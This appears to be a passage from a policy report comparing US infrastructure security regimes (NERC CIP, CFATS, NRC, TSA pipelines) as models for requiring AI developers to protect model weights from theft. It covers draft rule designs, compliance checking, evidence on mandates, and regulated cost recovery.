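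4. It carries out the plan by the date it set, unless its own senior manager for CIP, or a delegate, approves an extension.

The schedule leaves little room for dispute, because staff know what to do and by when, and an auditor can count the days between two evaluations. NERC also lists examples of acceptable proof, such as a patching tool's record of installation dates. *Security Patch Management*, published by Texas RE, which enforces the standards on the Texas grid, links the 35-day requirement to supplier security, one of the enforcers' priorities for 2026.

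But a utility can meet the schedule and still be exposed for a long time. If a supplier releases a patch the day after an evaluation, the utility can take 35 days to evaluate it and another 35 to act, and it can act by writing a plan that runs for months.

Critics in the industry also think the effort goes to the wrong places. A post on Energy Central, a website for utility professionals, objects that a utility cannot skip a patch by showing that it removes almost no risk. An earlier post on the site describes the reverse problem, in which weaknesses in custom software never get a patch. That problem would be larger at an AI developer, which writes much of its own software for training and running models.

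Fixed patching intervals also become outdated. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, published on 1 December 2026, cites a Microsoft report on a China-aligned group that used an AI attack tool. In several cases the group gained privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after first contact. The post argues that operators of industrial equipment cannot patch fast enough to keep up, and should put their control systems behind a single guarded entry point instead. A utility that did so would still have to apply every patch on schedule.

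Named controls also need exceptions, because some old equipment cannot carry them out. Under a 2008 FERC order, a utility has to apply for an exception, offer another protection and plan to phase the exception out. The CIP versions due in 2028 drop that process. A utility will be able to decide that a system cannot perform a required action and choose a substitute it considers equally effective. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the change but ordered NERC to set criteria for these exceptions, make utilities report them, and send FERC anonymised figures every year. FERC had reason to worry, because such an exception turns a named control back into a required result and lets the company judge whether it has achieved that result.

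### Eighteen results for chemical plants

For chemical plants, Congress chose required results from the start. According to CISA's *Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)*, Congress explicitly asked for performance standards because each plant faces different security problems. The authorising law, passed in 2006, barred officials from rejecting a plant's security plan because it lacked a particular measure. The Department of Homeland Security put the scheme into effect through its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) and developed 18 standards on matters such as the site perimeter, theft, sabotage, computers and record-keeping.

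Officials began with a list of more than 300 chemicals that someone could turn into weapons. They placed each high-risk plant in one of four tiers, according to CISA's *Regulatory Requirements that Satisfy CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)*. The plant then assessed its weaknesses against attack scenarios the department had defined, and wrote a plan for meeting each standard at the level its tier required. Officials evaluated the plan and then inspected the site (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

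Mitch and colleagues illustrate the advantage of requiring results with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would make the university close off part of an open campus, even though access controls on the building would work better and probably cost less.

With this flexibility, a company needs people who can assess its weaknesses and defend their choices, and the inspector has to judge whether those choices are good enough. Required results can also become outdated, even though they name no technology. Mitch and colleagues cite a federal audit which found that officials had not reviewed the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Some plants thought the guidance no longer applied to them.

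TSA's 2022 pipeline directive requires companies to patch critical systems "in a timely manner using a risk-based methodology", whereas NERC sets 35-day deadlines. An operator under the TSA directive can install a patch for a dangerous vulnerability quickly and delay a less important one. TSA settles what "timely" means when it approves a company's plan, and the plan then works much like a list of named controls that binds only that company.

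When the chemical scheme lapsed on 28 July 2023, CISA lost the power to make plants report their chemicals or carry out their approved plans, as its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)* explains. Named controls based on the same statute would have lapsed too, but they might have remained more useful afterwards, because a state or an insurer can adopt a published list of controls more easily than a plan written for one plant.

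### A described attacker

A requirement to secure a site means little unless it specifies the attacker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this with the design-basis threat, a described attacker that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. For sabotage, the public version (10 CFR 73.1) describes a well-trained and determined group that may attack from several directions with automatic weapons and explosives, get help from an insider, use a vehicle bomb or attack the plant's computers. The NRC keeps the finer details secret, including the size of the group.

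The requirement is performance-based, because the operator chooses its own guards, barriers and alarms to defend against an attacker the Commission describes. The operator can judge from that description when it has done enough, and inspectors use it to stage a mock assault at each power plant at least once every three years. The difficulty for operators is cost, because the Commission can make the described attacker stronger and every plant then has to keep up. NERC exempts computers that a plant protects under an NRC security plan from its patch schedule, so grid auditors have no role in overseeing them.

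The design-basis threat would need one large change for AI, which is to include foreign governments. NRC rules excuse operators from building defences specifically against an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. This is reasonable for a reactor, because the armed forces are supposed to stop a foreign army. No equivalent force protects a developer's network from a foreign hacking service, the attacker that worries people most. RAND's security levels could be used to define this threat, since each one already describes an attacker by staff, time and budget.

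### One duty for model weights, in three drafts

Suppose an agency wants to keep a model's weights from leaving the developer's systems, and its first draft requires only that developers "limit outbound traffic". A company could set its limit at 100 megabits per second, document it and pass an audit. At that rate, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte weight file (16 trillion bits) in about 44 hours, or over a weekend.

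| Limit on total outbound traffic | Whole file leaves in | 1 per cent leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 44 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 18.5 days |

Even a strict numerical limit can fail if it is loosely worded. A limit of 1 megabit per second on each machine protects very little if 1,000 machines hold the weights, because a thief can take a different slice from each and finish in about four and a half hours. Thieves can also round each weight to half as many bits, which halves every time in the table but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Network limits also don't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a pocket-sized drive.

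A prescriptive draft might therefore read:

> A developer must keep every usable copy of a covered model's weights inside a secure zone. It must send all traffic leaving the zone through a device that caps the total at 100 kilobits per second. It must disable removable drives on machines in the zone and review every alert from the device within 24 hours.

When a rule sets a specific cap on how fast data can leave, an engineer knows what to build, and an inspector can read the cap off the device. At the capped rate, copying out the model file would take five years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

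The cap becomes a problem when the developer sells access to the model, because the servers that answer customers also hold usable copies of the weights. If a billion people a day each receive 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models write, at about four bytes each, the servers send out 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the weight file. The cap would shut the service down, so the drafters would have to exempt customers' answers, and the exempt channel would have enough capacity to carry the weights out. They would then need another named control to check that the channel carries only answers. The cap works much better for a model that the company has not yet released.

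A performance-based draft avoids choosing the number:

> A developer must be able to detect and stop the theft of a covered model's weights before a total of 1 per cent of them have left its systems. It must be able to do this against an attacker with 100 people, a year and $10 million.

The attacker here is the one at RAND's SL4. One per cent of the weights is probably of little use without the rest. The company can now allow faster transfers if it detects theft sooner. If it allows 100 megabits per second, it has 27 minutes to notice the theft and cut the connection, and if it allows 1 megabit per second, it has 44 hours. It might choose a low cap for stored models and a fast alarm for the servers that answer customers. The inspector's job is much harder, because an inspector can't tell from the settings on any device whether the company would stop a theft in time.

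A tiered draft would sort the models first. Mitch and colleagues sketch three tiers based on the number of calculations used in training:

For a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must implement the named controls and achieve the required result. For a model trained with 10^23 to 10^26 operations, the developer must implement the named controls. For a smaller model, the developer must certify that it follows the named controls and must also register the model.

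Tiers spare small companies from defending minor models against foreign spies, and they let inspectors focus on the few companies that matter most. They also lead to disputes at the boundaries. The middle tier is so wide that it would include OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model trained with roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. Training effort is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the same ability with fewer operations. Any of these drafts would also need to exempt models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

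### What suits AI developers

Performance-based rules take a lot of work to administer because a competent reviewer has to assess every company's plan. With only a handful of frontier developers, that workload is as small as it is ever likely to be. TSA managed to review plans for 100 pipeline companies, although many had to submit theirs several times. Frontier developers can also afford the staff to write such plans, unlike the small medical practices that, according to Mitch and colleagues, struggled with the risk assessments required under the health privacy law.

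The speed at which AI developers change their systems also favours requiring results over naming controls. NERC will have needed roughly twelve years to accommodate virtualisation, and a developer would replace its hardware and its way of storing weights several times in that period. An agency could revise a list of named controls faster than NERC does, but probably not as fast as developers change their systems.

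Drafters who preferred named controls would also have trouble finding them. Mitch and colleagues took 126 security measures that RAND recommends for the middle levels, SL2 to SL4, and looked for them in five sets of published standards. Several had no explicit standard. The gaps included:

- monitoring of every interaction with the weights
- special hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while the model runs
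- regular attempts by the company's own staff to steal the weights
- limits on outbound traffic that slow a theft in progress

The last of these is the control in the prescriptive draft above, so an agency writing that draft today would have to invent its own specification, with no settled best practice to copy. Mitch and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and interim guidance in the meantime. NIST has begun publishing early drafts of AI standards to speed up agreement, though a standard written too early can lock in a poor method.

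Still, the case for named controls is strong for basic practices, such as changing default passwords, that are well understood and do not depend on how a company trains its models. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the exact rules for classified work were easier to understand and follow than looser ones. Other interviewees called such rules too rigid, and a cybersecurity expert warned that companies come to treat them as boxes to tick.

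### Inspecting for a theft that nobody saw

Mitch and colleagues give an example of a required result for the most powerful models, which is to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or tampering with the weights. This is a sensible goal, but it would be hard for an inspector to check whether a developer had met it.

An inspector could check a required result by waiting to see whether a failure, such as a theft of model weights, happens. This works tolerably for the grid, where a failure cuts off somebody's power, but badly when failures are rare. Suppose a developer's defences are poor enough that a state has a 5 per cent chance of stealing its weights in any year. The developer would still have about a 77 per cent chance of going five years without a theft. If six developers were equally careless, and the risks were independent, there would be about a one in five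 chance that none of them had a theft in five years. An inspector looking at a clean record could not tell careless companies from careful ones. Undiscovered thefts would make clean records even more common.

A large fine for losing its weights would also give a developer a reason not to look too hard for intruders, and not to report the ones it found. Even a developer that did everything a regulator could reasonably ask might lose its weights to a state prepared to spend $1 billion. It is safer to penalise a developer for being unable to resist a described attacker, something an inspector can test before any theft.

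A penetration test, in which authorised testers try to break in, is the most direct way to do that. It is the digital counterpart of the NRC's mock assaults. The testers could plant a worthless 2-terabyte file beside the real weights and try to get it out. The regulator would learn how long the company took to notice and how much of the file had left, which is the figure in the performance-based draft.

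Developers already hire private testers, but government teams can do things private ones cannot. Mitch and colleagues point out that some government teams use classified intelligence to copy the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers. Government teams also stay longer: a private test typically lasts two to three months, while CISA's testers once spent nearly 200 days on the defences of a single federal agency. A real intruder who went undetected for that long would have had time to steal a 2-terabyte file at 1 megabit per second, which takes 185 days.

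A failed security test proves that a weakness exists, but a pass is much weaker evidence that a system is secure. Government testers will not bribe an engineer or threaten an engineer's family, as a foreign intelligence service might. No test will match the attack assumed in RAND's SL5, which involves 1,000 people working for several years. A rule that demanded SL5 would therefore rely partly on inspectors' judgement, however it was worded.

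### Combining the forms

Most regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied combine named controls with required results, and their proposal for AI does too. Every covered developer would have to meet a baseline of named controls, roughly at RAND's SL3. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to achieve results between SL3 and SL4, using methods they choose and the regulator approves.

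Combining named controls with a required result addresses the main weakness of each. Named controls stop a company from neglecting basic security and defending that as its chosen approach. A required result stops it from completing a checklist while leaving an obvious route for theft open. Describing the attacker to defend against gives the company and its regulator the same idea of how much security is enough.

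The objection to a mixed rule is that a company has to keep the dated records that grid auditors want and also write, defend and update a plan as pipeline operators do. The regulator needs clerks to check the records and experts to judge the plans. Pipeline regulation has already moved toward a mixed rule. In 2023, TSA added yearly assessment plans, audit schedules and reports to its results-based directive. SecurityWeek's *TSA Updates Pipeline Cybersecurity Requirements* (2023) quotes Jason Christopher of Dragos, who praised the flexibility but hoped TSA would align the extra auditing with other regulators' rules to reduce the load.

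The objection is fair, and it would be close to decisive for 143,000 water systems. It is weaker for a handful of rich AI companies, but compliance would still take up their researchers' time. Proving compliance takes engineers away from their work, and strict limits on moving model weights slow down the people who use the weights most.

Drafters can reduce the double burden by naming only a few controls and applying them only to the systems that hold weights. They can also follow the payment card industry's standard, which lets a business replace a named control with another method if it shows that the method meets the same objective. For AI developers, a government test could provide that proof. FERC's trouble with self-granted exceptions suggests that a company should at least have to report each replacement.

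The rule also needs to be clear that following the list is not a defence. Otherwise a developer that had installed every named control could argue that it owed nothing more, even if it had not achieved the required result.

Finally, the numerical limits need to remain suitable for later models. If files grow from 2 to 20 terabytes, a cap of 100 kilobits per second will be ten times stricter than intended, and if engineers learn to compress weights further, it will be looser. An agency could instead cap the share of the weights that may leave in a year. For a 2-terabyte file, 1 per cent a year is about 5 kilobits per second, and the company would recalculate the rate for each new model.

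## Checking compliance, and the evidence on whether mandates work

A cap on outbound traffic protects model weights only if the developer sets it and leaves it on, so a regulator needs some way to check. Mitch and colleagues compared how American security regimes check compliance. They say they studied seven but list eight: the chemical, grid, nuclear, health privacy and payment card rules, two sets of rules for defence contractors, and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. They chose regimes that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether companies can opt out.

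The study also included interviews in early 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly about the protections AI developers find hardest to put in place. Some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration, and few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time. The study is therefore probably more reliable on the existing regimes than on AI developers.

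### Five ways of checking

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification: the company declares that it complies | Gaps the company knows about and admits | Honest mistakes and false statements |
| Third-party audit: an approved outside firm checks | Missing controls and poor records | Faults the firm lacks the skill or the incentive to find |
| Continuous monitoring: software scans systems regularly | Known flaws, soon after they appear | Unknown flaws, and intruders using genuine accounts |
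| Government inspection: officials visit or examine records | Differences between the written plan and daily practice | Companies the inspectors never reach |
| Penetration test: authorised testers try to break in | Small weaknesses that an attacker could combine | Methods the testers cannot use, such as bribery |

Self-certification is the cheapest method and has the worst record. In the early years of the health privacy law, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Department of Defense had a similar experience with contractors that held sensitive information. Its 2019 audit found that some did not ask for a second proof of identity at login, which the rules required. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract.

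Outside assessors can fail too. Payment card rules require merchants to have their websites scanned for flaws, and several companies sell the scans. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) ordered scans of a test website, made every repair the scanners asked for, and checked which flaws remained. None of the six scanners fully followed the industry's guidelines, and they certified merchants that still had major flaws. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool, and 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from compliant status. Merchants pay for their own scans, so a strict scanning company may lose customers to a lenient one.

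The problem with FedRAMP was delay. It could not keep up with cloud companies' requests for approval, and some agencies began using unapproved services. Slow checks can push users towards unchecked products, and this risk would be greater for AI because developers replace their models so quickly.

Government inspectors have less reason to please the companies they visit, but there are often too few of them. More than a million organisations handle health records under the privacy law. Between 2010 and 2023 the department's investigative staff fell by 30 per cent while breaches and complaints rose. At one point it had 60 investigators, or one for about 17,000 organisations. In 2024 the department's inspector general also found the audits too narrow to show whether organisations were protecting electronic records.

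Regulators make better use of a limited number of inspectors by requiring companies to report incidents and then visiting those with the most worrying reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with power plants. The method depends on companies reporting the right things, and British experience suggests they may not. Operators of essential services in Britain must report incidents that have "a significant impact on the continuity" of the service. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations as a Mandatory Cybersecurity Reporting Regime*, used freedom of information requests to collect the 2024 reports from each regulator. They found 30 cyber incidents, while the National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 serious ones in its 2024 reporting year.

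The gap probably overstates the failure, because the centre's figure covers a different 12 months and is not limited to companies with a duty to report. A bigger problem is that the duty depends on disruption to service. All five cyberattacks that met the reporting threshold for health care in England were ransomware, whereas 36 per cent of the attacks in the American government advisories that Ali and Hicks examined involved espionage. An AI developer with a similarly worded duty could have its weights stolen without having to report the theft, because its service would keep running.

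Scans and penetration tests do not depend on what a company chooses to report. A scan checks for known flaws, so it is good at finding an unpatched server but poor at detecting an intruder who uses an employee's password. Ali and Hicks cite CISA's analysis of 121 risk assessments from the 2022 fiscal year, in which valid accounts made up 54 per cent of the ways in. A penetration tester can try such an account and see how much access it gives.

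### What people who work under the grid rules think

The grid's CIP standards are among the oldest binding cybersecurity rules in American infrastructure, so they should offer some of the best evidence on whether mandates work. Sahin, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had worked with the standards for an average of 15 years for *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). Nineteen had implemented the standards, eleven had helped draft them and eight had audited companies against them. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between May and July 2024. Two researchers independently sorted the answers by theme, then compared results.

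All 22 thought the standards gave the industry a baseline it needed, and all said that preparing for an audit takes a lot of time. One consultant recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen said that some utilities take staff off operations and maintenance to prepare, and ten thought the effort was out of proportion to the security it added.

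Fourteen objected to the standards' zero tolerance for mistakes. A utility has to report a single missed patch, however minor, because "99.9% effectiveness is still non-compliant". Sixteen said some auditors came from office computing and did not understand the equipment that runs a power plant, so utilities spent audit time teaching them. The same number worried that detailed rules go out of date. For example, one former auditor said the password standard, which requires a mix of character types, ruled out the longer and simpler passphrases that security experts now prefer.

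Incident reporting was another weak point. All the participants found it unclear which attempted intrusions they had to report, and eight said utilities hesitated to report because they did not trust what would happen afterwards. Although most of the participants had worked on the utilities' side, which pays the fines, 17 still considered fines necessary and 12 thought the current ones too weak to deter everyone.

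The interviews are good evidence of where the regime wastes effort, but much weaker evidence that it keeps attackers out, because participants described their experience and did not measure intrusions. The sample was also small and leaned towards people who do the paperwork. On the other hand, people who have built careers around a set of rules are unlikely to call those rules useless.

### Gaps in the rules

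The Government Accountability Office (GAO) instead examined the text of the standards, comparing them in 2019 with NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. It published results for 12 categories of practice under the headings "identify" and "protect". The standards fully covered only one, controlling who can log in and what they can reach. They partly covered data security and left out the company's overall strategy for managing risk.

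A utility can follow the NIST framework voluntarily, so a gap in the text of the standards does not prove that its security falls short. But GAO also found that FERC had approved the threshold for the strictest rules without an analysis of a simultaneous attack on many smaller sites below it.

FERC agreed with both findings. Its June 2020 request for public comment led to the monitoring standard, CIP-015. Its March 2026 protections for low-impact sites addressed the risk of coordinated attacks. GAO now counts both recommendations as implemented. Outside review improved the rules, but slowly, since no control centre has to comply with CIP-015 until nine years after GAO's report.

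GAO had also reported in earlier testimony that the electricity industry lacked metrics to tell how much security spending was improving the security of smart grid systems.

### Counting breaches before and after

A more direct test is to count breaches before and after a rule takes effect. Grindal's *What Work?* (2021) does this for four American interventions, using the breach reports companies must file with state governments. It fits a trend to the reports from before each intervention and checks whether the trend changed afterwards, allowing for changes in what companies had to report.

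| Intervention | Effect on reported breaches |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts data security law | None found |
| Federal health records law (the HITECH Act) | None found |
| Federal Trade Commission case against Wyndham Hotels | None found |
| New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies | About 27 fewer in the following year |

Grindal thought differences in scope, content and penalties might explain why only New York's rules worked, and warned that the result might not apply elsewhere. The result still shows that a binding rule can reduce breaches.

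Laws that require only disclosure look less promising. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) reports no decrease for any type of company, breach or law. These laws require a company to tell people that it has lost their data, but not to protect the data in any particular way. The result is evidence against relying on publicity, but it has little bearing on rules that require security measures.

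Studies of this kind are hard to interpret because a good rule makes companies better at noticing intrusions, so reported breaches can rise while security improves. Better statistics cannot fully remove this problem. The evidence also comes mostly from thefts of personal data, which are common enough to count. Serious attacks on pipelines or nuclear plants are too rare for a before-and-after comparison, and so are thefts of model weights.

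Mitch and colleagues also concluded that public data on companies' security were too limited to show which regimes produce the best results. They found that badly staffed or badly checked regimes have more security gaps. This finding helps anyone designing a regime, but it does not establish that a well-designed mandate would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### Compliance and security

Critics of mandates often say that compliance is not security, and much of the evidence above supports them. Certified shopping sites had serious flaws, and grid staff said that gathering compliance evidence took them away from protecting systems. A company that has passed its audit may also believe it is safer than it is.

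Defenders of mandates usually reply that critics compare the mandate with what a well-run company would do anyway, when its main purpose is to make badly run companies spend money. European surveys give this some support. For *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveyed 1,080 professionals, mostly at large organisations. Seventy per cent said regulatory compliance was the main driver of their security spending. Asked what the spending had achieved, 41 per cent cited better risk management and 35 per cent cited faster or more accurate detection of incidents. In an earlier edition, *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, most organisations expected to raise their security budgets to comply with new EU rules.

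These are companies' own accounts, with no comparison group. Regulation seems to increase security spending more reliably than it changes security practices. Twenty-eight per cent of the organisations still took more than three months to patch critical flaws, and 30 per cent had not assessed their security in the past year.

There is also a theoretical case for mandates. *Building Resilience in Cybersecurity* (2022) mathematically models connected organisations that each decide how much to invest in security. In the model, organisations left alone invest too little for the network as a whole, and requiring them to invest more makes the network safer. Strict requirements for organisations with few connections make little difference. The model is much simpler than any real industry, but it fits the interconnected grid.

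AI developers are not connected in that way, but the argument about laggards may be even stronger for them. If several companies have models of similar ability, a thief can target the company with the weakest defences, and excellent security at the others does little to stop the thief from getting such a model. A baseline that changes nothing at the most careful developer could still be worthwhile if it forces the least careful one to improve.

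The burden on careful companies is a reason to change how regulators check compliance. Fourteen of the grid interviewees wanted longer gaps between audits for utilities with good records, and 12 wanted simpler or automated evidence collection. A regulator could also start with a break-in test of a developer and ask for detailed records only where the test exposed a problem. This would avoid some paperwork, although passing the test would be weaker evidence of good security than failing it would be of bad security.

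### What an inspector of AI developers would need

An inspectorate for AI developers would be small compared with most. Sixty investigators once covered more than a million health organisations, and the same number would be enough to assign ten to each of six developers. The main difficulty would be finding people with the right skills.

**Security clearances.** To judge whether a developer could resist a foreign intelligence service, inspectors need to know how those services work, and much of that information is classified. Inspectors would also become targets, because they would know where each company keeps its weights and how it protects them. The government would therefore have to vet them before they started work, which can take months.

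Inspectors would need to see the systems that hold the weights, including those in cloud companies' data centres, and to compare the written security plan with what staff do. They would also need to speak to engineers without managers present. Mitch and colleagues suggest letting employees report violations confidentially to the regulator, with protection against retaliation. This could reveal problems that an announced visit would miss, such as researchers routinely copying weights to a less secure system to save time. Inspectors would rarely need a copy of the weights, and the law could forbid them to take one.

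**Technical skill.** Inspectors who know only office networks would probably make the same mistakes at AI companies that grid staff complained their auditors made. People who understand both security and large-scale model training are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than government agencies usually do. Even ordinary security staff are hard to recruit, and 76 per cent of organisations in ENISA's survey had trouble attracting cybersecurity staff. Secondments from national laboratories or intelligence agencies might help. Hiring from the developers would bring in knowledge quickly but would require rules to stop inspectors from reviewing a recent employer.

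A regulator that kept the inspection reports on every developer in one place would be a target. It would have to protect those reports at least as well as the developers protect their model weights, and Congress could exempt them from the public-records requests that worried the water utilities. When Ali and Hicks asked British regulators about cyber incidents, Scottish health officials named the attack technique used in one, while the water inspectorate for England and Wales cited national security and refused to give even broad categories.

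Under complete secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the mandate worked, which is already the problem with the existing regimes. Publishing anonymous totals, as Mitch and colleagues propose, works less well with six companies than with six hundred, because readers could often guess which company a figure described. Congress could instead have GAO, which already reviews classified programmes, examine the full records each year and publish its judgement of whether developers' defences were improving.

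## Paying for it: regulated rates and AI companies' revenue

A company under a binding security rule pays both for the protection and for proving to inspectors that it is in place. Regulated utilities can usually recover both costs from their customers, so one objection to copying the grid's rules is that utilities can bear the cost of a mandate more easily than AI developers can. The objection has some force, but utilities recover their costs less easily than it implies, and AI developers are not all the same size.

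### How a utility recovers its costs

Most households cannot choose whose wires bring them electricity, so regulators set the price. State commissions set most household rates, and FERC sets rates for interstate transmission. The regulator works out how much the utility needs to collect in a year and divides that among its customers. Leaving taxes aside, the total has three parts:

- approved running costs, such as wages and software subscriptions, which the utility recovers without any profit
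- depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its working life
- an allowed return on the money still tied up in equipment (the "rate base"), which pays interest to lenders and a profit to shareholders

Suppose a utility with a million customers spends $50 million on security equipment that will last 20 years. The regulator allows a return of 8 per cent, and the equipment costs $5 million a year to run. In the first year the utility collects $2.5 million for depreciation, $4 million in return and $5 million for running costs, a total of $11.5 million, or $11.50 per customer. The return shrinks each year as customers pay off the equipment.

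| Year | Depreciation | Return | Running costs | Charge per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.5 million | $4.0 million | $5 million | $11.50 |
| 2 | $2.5 million | $3.8 million | $5 million | $11.30 |
| 20 | $2.5 million | $0.2 million | $5 million | $7.70 |
| All 20 years | $50 million | $42 million | $100 million | $192 |

The utility profits only from the return on capital, so its shareholders gain more when it buys equipment than when it hires people to monitor alarms. This is a problem for security, because much of the cost is staff time, training and subscriptions.

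Regulators can also refuse to let a utility pass an expense on to customers. In a prudence review, the regulator asks whether a reasonable manager would have made the same decision with the information available at the time. If it found that $10 million of the $50 million was wasteful, shareholders would bear that part and the first-year charge would fall to $10.20. A mandate makes the utility's case easier because the utility had to buy something, but the regulator can still find that it paid too much. The utility also has to describe its defences to justify the cost, so FERC accepts two versions of a filing, one public and one with the sensitive details.

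Rates also change slowly, and regulators generally cannot raise them to make up for past spending. If the new rates in the example began two years after the equipment went into service, the utility would never collect the first two years' charges of $22.8 million. Many utilities avoid some of this loss because their regulators let them update rates every year by a formula, or record certain costs and collect them later.

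### Order 893, the incentive that nobody used

In 2021 Congress told FERC to reward utilities for voluntary spending on cybersecurity, which FERC did in Order 893, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023). The spending must materially improve security and must not already be required by law, a reliability standard or a settlement. FERC presumes that monitoring inside networks and membership of the Department of Energy's threat-sharing programme qualify, and a utility can argue for other spending case by case. If a utility installs monitoring before the reliability standard CIP-015 requires it to, the reward ends when that requirement takes effect.

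The reward lets the utility treat running costs as if they were equipment. It adds the expense to its rate base, recovers it over up to five years and earns a return on the unrecovered balance. On a $2 million monitoring contract recovered in equal yearly payments over five years, an 8 per cent return totals about $480,000. Much of that only compensates the utility for collecting the money later than it otherwise could have.

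FERC had also proposed rewarding utilities with an extra two percentage points of return on equity, but dropped the idea because it thought the deferral was enough and wanted to limit the cost to customers. Ohio's consumer advocate objected even to the deferral, since customers pay more in total when a utility spreads a cost over time and earns a return on it. FERC replied that customers also benefit from paying later. Commissioner James Danly thought the rule fell short of what Congress had asked for, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

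No utility had applied for the incentives by September 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024) attributes this to the size of the reward, the short list of purchases presumed eligible and the risk of a contested filing, in which legal fees could exceed the benefit. The lack of applicants is hard to explain if the reward was worth having, though a law firm with utility clients might be expected to favour bigger rewards. In August 2026 the regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition, still offered only the deferral.

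FERC also excluded sales of power at market prices. A company that makes such sales can seek the reward only by filing a separate cost-based rate, which requires complex accounts it otherwise doesn't need. Morgan Lewis notes that much of the country's power is sold at negotiated prices. Generating companies that sell this way must meet the CIP standards if their plants are part of the bulk-power system, but no approved rate guarantees that they recover the cost, so they depend on the market price to cover it. They are the grid's closest parallel to AI developers, and they have operated under binding security rules for well over a decade.

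### Pipelines and city water systems

Pipelines recover costs less directly than electric utilities. FERC regulates the rates of interstate gas pipelines in much the same way, but a pipeline may go years between rate cases, and it sometimes has to offer discounts to keep customers who could use a competitor. Oil and fuel pipelines such as Colonial mostly raise their rates under a yearly ceiling that follows an inflation index, and one company's extra security spending does not raise that ceiling. In either case, the cost of a sudden order such as TSA's comes out of profit first, and the company may not recover it later.

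Most city water systems have no shareholders and earn no allowed return. The city council or a local board sets the rates, and the system borrows for equipment by issuing bonds or taking subsidised loans. Officials who approve a security budget therefore have to defend higher water bills to voters, which helps explain why cost was an issue in the lawsuit against EPA's memorandum.

The size of the system matters even more. Suppose a town with 1,000 connections pays a contractor $40,000 a year to look after its control system and spends another $14,000 a year paying off new equipment. Each household pays $54 a year. In a city with 100,000 connections, the same spending would add 54 cents a year per household, although a bigger system would need more protection. A small utility has the legal right to recover its costs but may still be unable to afford them, because too few customers share them.

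Small electric utilities face a milder version of the same problem. The official estimate is that the stronger protections for low-impact grid systems, which FERC approved in March 2026, will cost 406 small companies about $34,000 each, and that this is not a significant burden. Tammer Haddad, an individual commenter, asked that support for small utilities accompany the proposal, but FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved the standard unchanged.

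### What the official estimates count

The government regularly estimates the cost of the CIP standards, but counts only the paperwork. In February, FERC (2026) put it at 833,369 hours and $64.4 million a year, with 1,492 American companies registered under NERC's standards. In June, FERC (2026) revised the estimate to 683,088 hours and $52.8 million. It fell mainly because FERC changed how it counted the hours for CIP-003, which covers security policies and low-impact systems, so the drop does not show that the rules became cheaper to follow.

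The figure looks low even as an estimate of paperwork. In February FERC assumed that nine of the main standards take each of 400 companies 600 hours a year, but a consultant interviewed by Sahin and colleagues recalled a company spending about 2,000 hours on evidence for one audit. More importantly, the figure excludes the cost of the security itself. In 2019 Virginia let one utility, Dominion, spend $910.3 million over ten years on cybersecurity, physical security and telecommunications, according to comments that FERC summarised in Order 893. That is about $91 million a year, more than FERC's paperwork estimate for the whole industry. Not all of Dominion's spending was on cybersecurity or required by the CIP standards, but it suggests that the official figure covers only a small part of the true cost.

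TSA estimated that its proposed pipeline and rail rule would cost companies $2.15 billion over ten years, discounted to give less weight to later spending. Without discounting, and with the agency's own costs included, TSA put the total at $3.09 billion.

| Estimate | Yearly cost | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CIP standards, June 2026 | $52.8 million | Paperwork only |
| TSA's proposed rule, pipelines | About $83 million | Security measures and paperwork at 115 companies |
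| TSA's proposed rule, all industries | About $309 million | The same at 293 companies, plus TSA's supervision |

The pipeline share is roughly $720,000 a year per company. TSA warned that its figures might be too high because it lacked data on what companies already did, and so counted measures that many had adopted under the directives. The figures might also be too low in places, since TSA left out the cost of fixing some of the weaknesses companies would find.

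TSA also estimated the cost of a lighter version of the rule, which would have required companies to name responsible people, identify their critical systems, report incidents and write a response plan. It would have cost $84 million over ten years after discounting, about 4 per cent of the full rule. Nearly all the expense therefore lies in protecting and testing systems, and a cheap rule probably requires little of either. TSA expected to spend about $19 million on supervision over the ten years, well under 1 per cent of the full rule's cost.

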